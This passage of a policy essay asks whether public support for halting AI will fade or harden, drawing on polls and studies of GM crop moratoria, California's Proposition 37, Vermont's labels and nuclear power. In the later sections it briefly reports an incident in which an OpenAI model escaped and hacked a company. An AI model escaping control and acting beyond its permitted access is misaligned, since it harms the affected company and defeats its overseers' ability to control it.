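- In 2021, the lower house asked for a report on how GM and conventional farms could coexist and on who would pay for contamination. The extension that year also explicitly covered gene-edited plants, according to GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021).
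- In 2025, the government wanted time to finish a special law on new breeding techniques. Swissinfo reports that it hoped to avoid a legal vacuum.

In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no evidence that GM crops harmed health or the environment, but parliament voted later that year to extend the moratorium again. The politicians who supported a pause "until we know more" evidently had other concerns too, or did not trust the findings.

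Swiss opposition to GM food did not weaken during the halt, though the halt may have lasted because it had become the normal state of affairs. Among Swiss people with a view, the share who wanted GM food encouraged fell from 34% in 1996 to 20% in 2010. Ohne Gentechnik's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* cites a later survey in which 73% rejected GM crops and 79% supported extending the moratorium. Ohne Gentechnik is a trade body for GM-free food, but the survey was by swiss-food.ch, a platform financed by the agricultural companies Syngenta and Bayer, which would have preferred the opposite result.

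At least 6% of respondents in that survey must have supported an extension without rejecting GM crops, possibly because they were comfortable with the existing policy. Support for the moratorium was also 23 points higher than in the 2005 vote, probably in part because poll respondents, unlike voters, had not just been exposed to a campaign against it.

The Swiss moratorium expires unless parliament extends it, so its opponents would win if parliament did nothing. But extension is the political default, because ending the moratorium would require somebody to decide how GM and conventional farms should share the countryside, and extending it postpones that decision. In 2025 the lower house voted for an extension by 153 to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering*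 (2025) reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it and two members abstained.

Swiss voters declined to extend the country's nuclear moratorium. Extending it required a new national vote, whereas extending the GM moratorium required only a majority in parliament, and opponents would have had to collect signatures to force a vote. The nuclear halt also threatened a source of electricity that people used, so procedure can't explain the whole difference. The most plausible explanation is that steady public opposition to GM crops made it safe for politicians to extend the GM moratorium, and few people lost enough from it to have a reason to fight it. No national vote has tested support for the GM moratorium since 2005.

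### How a two-to-one lead disappeared in California

Proposition 37, which Californians voted on in November 2012, would have required labels on food made from GM plants or animals. Although it would have regulated GM food rather than halted it, it is one of the best-documented cases of a popular restriction on a technology facing a well-funded counter-argument.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* reports two polls the newspaper ran with the University of Southern California. Truthout's *Support for California GMO labeling proposal drops following industry-funded ad blitz* reports three polls by Pepperdine University. The official result comes from the ballot record *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012).

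| Poll or vote, 2012 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperdine, mid-September | 67% | – |
| Los Angeles Times, 17–23 September | 61% | 25% |
| Pepperdine, early October | 48% | – |
| Los Angeles Times, 15–21 October | 44% | 42% |
| Pepperdine, late October | 39% | 50% |
| Result, 6 November | 48.6% | 51.4% |

Seed and food companies, led by Monsanto, paid for most of the opposition. Food Safety News' *Big setback for right to know about GM foods* (2012) reports campaign funds of $45.6 million against the measure and $8.9 million for it, while McFadden and Lusk give almost $45 million and almost $11 million. By both counts, opponents had at least four times as much money as supporters.

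In the two Los Angeles Times polls, support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17, while the undecided share stayed at 14%, so on balance people were changing sides rather than making up their minds for the first time. The supporters' campaign planned to start television advertising only in late October. Supporters did better in the final vote than in the last polls, perhaps because voters had finally heard both sides, though the Pepperdine poll may have been inaccurate.

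Five weeks before the election, McFadden and Lusk asked 1,003 Californians how they would vote. They then showed a random half a real advertisement against the measure and the other half a real one in favour, and asked again.

| Advertisement shown | Yes before | Yes after | Switched to no | Switched to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against (503 people) | 74.6% | 58.8% | 95 | 16 |
| In favour (500 people) | 76.2% | 75.8% | 38 | 36 |

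Seeing the opposing advertisement once cut support by almost 16 points. The supporting advertisement had no effect on average, possibly because three-quarters of viewers already agreed with it. The survey measured voting intentions straight afterwards, so it can't show how long the effect lasted, but opponents could repeat their advertisements until election day.

The opposing advertisement attacked loopholes in the measure, such as its exemption for prepared food, and did not try to persuade viewers that GM food was safe. People can keep all their doubts about a technology and still vote against a particular restriction because it looks badly designed.

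Cost was an even stronger objection. Before showing the advertisements, McFadden and Lusk asked the measure's 756 supporters whether they would still vote yes if it raised food costs by a randomly chosen amount between 5 and 25%. Only 388 would, and even at the low end of the range more than 30% withdrew their support. This overstates how weak support was, because the researchers gave the measure's opponents no reason to change their minds. The question also stated the extra cost as a fact, whereas the two sides in the real campaign disputed it.

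The drop in support for Proposition 37 was not unusual, however. Jarvis (2013) examined decades of California polls in *Where Did They Go* and found that support for ballot propositions almost always falls during the campaign. A large early lead for any new law may partly reflect how few objections people have heard.

Party also seems to have mattered more to the vote than to views of GM food. In the 2017 survey of 501 Americans, liberals, moderates and conservatives were about equally opposed to the food. But Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, compared results across California's precincts and found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of support for Proposition 37. They projected that a similar measure would win in only three of the fifty states. Precinct totals can't show how individuals voted, but McFadden and Lusk also found conservatives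 less likely to favour the measure. People of both parties may dislike a technology equally but disagree about whether government should act on it.

### Do people relax when they learn more?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with hundreds of local meetings and a questionnaire that about 37,000 people returned. Most respondents were hostile to GM crops. The debate's organisers concluded that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became.

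Critics replied that anyone could attend the meetings or fill in the questionnaire, so people who already opposed GM crops were the most likely to do so. In that case, strong opposition would have led people to take part, rather than the reverse. To guard against this, the organisers had also recruited small groups of people with no prior involvement, who met twice and read about the subject in between. They too became more worried about the risks, although they also saw more benefits in some uses, such as medicine. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups had only about 80 members in total and there was no control group. A separate survey of a representative sample found the public uneasy, but much less firmly opposed than the debate's participants.

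In Eurobarometer surveys, British support for GM food fell from 46% in 2002 to 35% in 2005. It is unclear whether Britain's public debate caused this, because the 15-country average fell by about as much and most of those countries had held no such debate. British support was back at 44% by 2010, so any hardening of opinion among the wider public did not last.

In a 2017 survey of 501 Americans, the most extreme opponents of GM food knew the least science but thought they understood GM food best. Respondents rated their own understanding of GM food and then answered 15 true-or-false questions about science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. For each additional point of opposition on a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding 0.26 points higher, also on a seven-point scale, but scored 1.35 points lower on the test, which ran from −45 to 45. The pattern also appeared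 when the researchers reversed the order of the questions about opposition and understanding.

They found a similar gap between confidence and knowledge in France and Germany, although the fall in actual knowledge there was not statistically significant. Most of the knowledge test had little to do with GM food, and people can reasonably oppose GM food for reasons that don't involve science, such as the power of seed companies. But 73% of those who expressed some opposition or concern in a follow-up survey gave health or safety as their main reason.

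A correlation can't show that teaching people the science would reduce opposition, and experiments have had mixed results. In one with more than 1,600 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain, none of several information strategies improved attitudes, and all of them made people less likely to choose GM products. This fits Druckman and Bolsen's finding that people with an opinion about GM food interpret new facts to suit it. In a more recent experiment, students who spent five weeks learning how genetic modification works became more favourable to GM food and more willing to eat it. The results may differ because the students studied biology for weeks, whereas the consumers read material about the merits of GM food once. Neither experiment asked participants whether they supported a halt.

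### What labels did in Vermont

Vermont was the only American state where a GM food labelling law took effect, on 1 July 2016. A federal law replaced it within weeks, but the labels stayed on many products for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used 7,871 responses to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country before and after labelling began. It reports that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%.

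The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other states from the change in Vermont and assumes that the two changes would otherwise have been equal. On a five-point scale, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.854 to 3.617, while average concern in other states rose from 3.229 to 3.273. The estimated effect is therefore (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229), or about −0.28.

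That is a reduction of roughly 7%. The 19% figure comes from a version of the model that gives Vermont its own trend. Opposition there had been rising before the law, so this version assumes it would have kept rising, which doubles the estimated effect to −0.59. The individual surveys raise further doubts.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
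| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017, the gap was almost the same as three years earlier. Most of the apparent effect comes from unusually high opposition in Vermont just before the labels appeared and unusually low opposition four months after. The labels may have reassured people briefly, or heated debate before the law took effect may have raised opposition temporarily.

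The two samples also answered different questions. Interviewers telephoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while an online survey asked people elsewhere how concerned they were about GM food as a health hazard. The method removes a constant difference between answers to the two questions, but not any tendency for the news to change answers to one question more than the other.

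Many scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels because people might take them as a warning. Opposition to genetically modified food in Vermont did not rise after labels appeared there. The Vermont data are better evidence against this common fear than for a large benefit from labelling. Since 2018 the United States has had a national labelling standard that uses the word "bioengineered" (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025, *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*).

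### Europe loosens its rules for gene editing

Gene editing lets scientists make small changes to a plant's own genes, often without adding any from another species. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a law that regulates many of these plants less strictly than older GM crops (Council of the EU, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Most of the law will apply from July 2028.

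According to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), the EU law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants, unless they tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide. More heavily altered plants will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and national governments may ban farmers from growing them even after the EU authorises them.

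Public opinion reflects the distinction to some extent, although the best evidence is old. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, respondents considered two ways of making apples resist disease so that growers could use less pesticide. Among people with a view, 33% supported adding a gene from another species or a bacterium, and 55% supported adding one from a wild apple. Only 27% supported GM food in general.

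The first kind of apple is GM food by any ordinary definition, so its 6-point advantage probably comes from the description of the benefit. The further 22 points for the second kind suggest that many people object mainly to crossing the species boundary. Respondents judged a short, favourable description of a product they couldn't buy, before opponents had a chance to reply. The survey predates the gene-editing tools that the new law covers, so support for the law could be higher or lower than 55%.

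Opponents are already objecting. Inf'OGM (2026), a French organisation critical of GM crops, calls the law a deregulation of most "new GMOs". In England, which has its own looser rules, the High Court has agreed to hear a challenge from campaigners, partly over the government's decision not to require labels. The EU will require labels on lightly edited seed so that farmers know what they are planting, but not on the food shoppers buy. Many Europeans may therefore first eat gene-edited food without noticing, as Americans did with GM food.

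## Is opinion on AI likely to follow either course?

Most Americans once opposed building more nuclear plants and now favour it, whereas European opposition to GM food has lasted for decades. Support for halting AI could fade as people gain experience of AI and hear about the drawbacks of a halt, or it could harden after a serious incident or once a halt becomes law.

Support for a pause starts high, at least when pollsters offer no alternative. In September 2026, Data for Progress reported that 68% of likely voters supported Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while 25% opposed it, according to the news site Common Dreams. *From graduation boos to voter unease* (2026) cites Gallup's finding that 71% of Americans oppose a local AI data centre, more than the 53% who oppose a nearby nuclear plant.

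### Seven features of the three technologies

The last two columns give each feature's likely effect on support for halting AI and how good the evidence for that effect is.

| Feature | Nuclear power | GM crops and food | AI | Support for a halt should | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use and visible benefit | Everyone uses electricity, but few notice its source | European shoppers saw little benefit | More than a billion people use it | Fade | Moderate for benefits, weak for use |
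| Substitutes | Coal, gas, later renewables | Ordinary crops | Existing AI models | Last | Weak |
| Sudden accidents | Three major ones | None, but unrelated food scares | An escaped model hacked a company | Last, if something worse happens | Moderate for nuclear power, weak for AI |
| A halt in force | In several countries | In the EU and Switzerland | Not for development, though New York paused new data centres | Fade, unless a law passes | Weak |
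| Organised campaigns | Broad protest movement against utilities | Environmental groups and farmers against seed companies | Small protest groups and local residents against very rich companies | Fade | Moderate |
| Division by party | Modest in the United States | Small on the food, larger on labelling | Small on regulation, larger on a ban | Unclear | Weak |
| Trust in developers | Low even before Three Mile Island | Low, as was trust in regulators | Very low | Last | Moderate, but only correlations |

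The evidence on benefits is the most consistent. Rowe and Watermeyer, reviewing research on GM food for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found that people who saw benefits in it were consistently more willing to accept it. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, notes that medical biotechnology has always been more popular than food biotechnology. Opinion on AI could divide in the same way, with people accepting a halt to better chatbots but not to systems that might find new drugs, although a single halt would usually stop both.

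Using AI is weaker evidence of seeing a benefit in it. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that many people feel they have no choice about using it, at work or as consumers. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre.

Substitutes matter differently to consumers and governments. A halt to more powerful systems would let people keep the AI they already have, so most would lose nothing they now use. But while a country can grow ordinary maize instead of GM maize, it may have nothing to match a rival that builds more powerful AI.

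Organised opposition to AI is growing from a small base. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes protests in India, Britain and France. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of American data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Alexander's *American opposition to AI grows* (2026) quotes a Democratic pollster who describes the movement as "bottom up", with politicians following voters.

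Public opinion could depend a great deal on whether a party takes up the cause. The blog *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic politician will build a movement around banning AI, because a simple radical demand is easier to sell than careful regulation. It cites a British survey in which the two groups most hostile to AI made up 45% of the population. If one party led the movement, support could harden among its own voters and fall among the other side's. In the Data for Progress poll, which came out before Trump rejected a slowdown, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill.

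### Where published comparisons disagree

Writers with opposite aims have used the nuclear precedent to predict a strong public reaction to an AI accident. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants American AI to stay ahead, warns that a single large disaster could destroy public trust and urges the government to prevent one. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* advises people who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to have allies and policies ready for such a reaction.

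Sources disagree about how much nuclear accidents damaged the industry. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* attributes much of the American slowdown to economic trends and regulation already under way. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes Jim Prosser, who says that disasters killed the industry, but that it had no trust to draw on because it had spent two decades talking over the public. American polls fit the last two views better, since much of the opposition to new plants predated Three Mile Island.

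*Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against GM crops, treats GM food as the better precedent for AI because AI had not had a serious accident as of 2023. European opposition to GM food rose sharply after events with no logical connection to its safety, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. If the precedent holds, support for halting AI could harden without an AI disaster. The author, who has joined AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten more hours drawing lessons for AI.

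The study concluded that a pause was unlikely soon, mainly because protesters had no allies in power. That obstacle is smaller now that members of Congress have proposed a pause. The study also judged that AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies once had, which looks doubtful. American biotechnology companies spent just over $140 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2003, or about $23 million a year. A commenter on the companion post, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, cites $957 million of American technology lobbying in 2023. If even a tenth of that concerned AI, it would be four times the annual biotechnology figure, or more than twice as much after adjusting for inflation.

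Other writers think trust matters more than either accidents or benefits. Ngaire Woods of the University of Oxford argues in The Manila Times (2026) that most people can't evaluate safety claims about GM food, vaccines or AI, so they judge the institutions behind them. Woods points out that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more excited about AI than Americans are, and also trust their governments more. Four countries are weak evidence, because others may not fit the pattern. Zhang and Dafoe also consider distrust a compelling explanation for opposition to GM food in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

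Distrust could lead people to prefer a halt over regulation, because rules work only if companies follow them and officials enforce them. The forced-choice polls didn't test this.

AI may not closely resemble either technology. One commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* thinks AI is more like the railways, which were too profitable and too important to national power for protesters to stop. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) mentions both the protests that slowed nuclear power and the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines but were defeated.

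### Will support fade?

Experience alone doesn't reliably make people more favourable to a technology. *Artificial Debates* reports that the share of Americans who thought digital technology had made the world better fell from 65% in 2000 to 51% in 2013, while the internet was becoming part of daily life. By 2022, 64% thought social media had been bad for democracy. Woods likewise reports that the share who thought GM food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, after Americans had been eating it for two decades. The two GM food polls may have been worded differently, and many people didn't know how much GM food they ate. AI use and worry about AI also grew together in 2025.

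However, none of these figures measured support for a halt. People came to view social media more negatively, but its owners kept developing it, and the same could happen with AI.

There is better evidence that hearing about costs reduces support. If Sanders and Casar's bill lost 17 points to its opponents, as California's labelling measure did in a month of heavy advertising, it would lead by only 51% to 42%. This is only an illustration, because a labelling law and an AI halt have different costs, and higher food prices are easier to imagine than a cure that arrives five years late.

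Opponents of a halt would also have to rely on goals that the public ranks fairly low. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of Americans think it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer think the same about competing with China, compared with 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. Opponents might do better to argue that regulation can keep AI under control without a halt. The ban that the AI Policy Institute asked about lost most of its support when people could choose guardrails instead, without any mention of the ban's downsides.

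### Will it harden?

The escape of OpenAI's model in July 2026 partly tested the prediction about incidents. Company leaders and politicians reacted quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) reports that Trump raised the possibility of more controls, and that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for ways to "buy time". By mid-September, though, Trump had rejected a slowdown.

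The public's reaction was much weaker than after Three Mile Island, as far as the available polls can show. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that the share of Americans with no opinion on building nuclear plants fell from over 20% to under 10% immediately after the accident. The accident took up 40% of the evening television news in its first week. It also came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up.

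The essay argues that news coverage, fiction and distrust affect the public's reaction more than the size of an accident does. It claims that European reactions to Chernobyl were unrelated to how much radiation harmed each country, though Renn concluded that fallout did matter. AI is already the subject of films and distrust, but it seems to have lacked the news coverage, since few of Engagious' participants knew of the escaped model. An incident that injured people and dominated the news for weeks would be a much better test. Even then, the nuclear polls suggest that perhaps half of the initial change in opinion would disappear within a year.

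The second route to hardening is law. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by a critic of long pauses, divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, an early form of genetic engineering. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made permanent in 1963. Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

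The critic expects an AI pause to join the second group, for two reasons:

- **Proof of safety.** Nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, so a pause that requires proof would continue by default.
- **A sudden jump.** Better computers would become available during the pause. Lifting it would let developers use them all at once, and the longer the pause lasted, the more frightening that would be.

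The essay puts the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

This argument is mostly about what governments would do, and a law can last without public support growing. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops survived partly because few people lost much from it. A halt to AI would immediately cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, giving them strong reason to campaign against an extension. The essay acknowledges that any country that broke an international pause could become enormously rich.

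The AI halts so far have been too short or too narrow to test whether people come to favour a halt once they have one. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, but this stopped people from using the models, not development. In July 2026, New York became the first state to enforce a moratorium on building data centres, for one year, according to a WIRED post quoted in Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). If support for that moratorium rises in New York by the time it expires, but support for a similar one doesn't rise in comparable states, that would be some evidence that having the moratorium increased support for it.

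For now, the evidence is strongest for the part of the fading prediction about costs. Support for a halt will probably fall during any serious campaign over one, and rise after a bad incident before partly falling back. People's dislike of AI will probably change much less.

### Two cases chosen for their opposition

People compare AI with nuclear power and GM food because both met strong opposition, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 20 new technologies alarm the public, people distrust the developers of all 20, and only two technologies face a lasting halt. Someone who studied just those two might conclude that distrust of developers leads to lasting halts, even though people also distrusted the developers of the 18 that avoided one.

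Such a comparison leaves out cases such as nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Zhang and Dafoe point out that people must rely on experts to judge its risks, as they do with AI and GM food. Yet a review of 11 surveys in developed countries found that the public thought nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, though many people were unsure.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* considers a wider range of technologies, including nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and experiments to cool the climate. It estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's moratorium on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. But its author spent only a few hours on each case and selected technologies that had met protests. One commenter describes a bias in the other direction. If protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume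 it would have failed anyway and not count it as a halt.

Even without these biases, two cases are too few to tell which of seven features mattered. Comparing countries with the same technology is more informative. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* notes that public support for nuclear power was similar in France and Germany, but that only the German movement, which had the Green Party as an ally, largely succeeded in stopping new plants. This suggests that political allies can decide whether a halt happens even where opinion is similar. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI by asking identical questions about a halt in several countries now, before their laws diverge.
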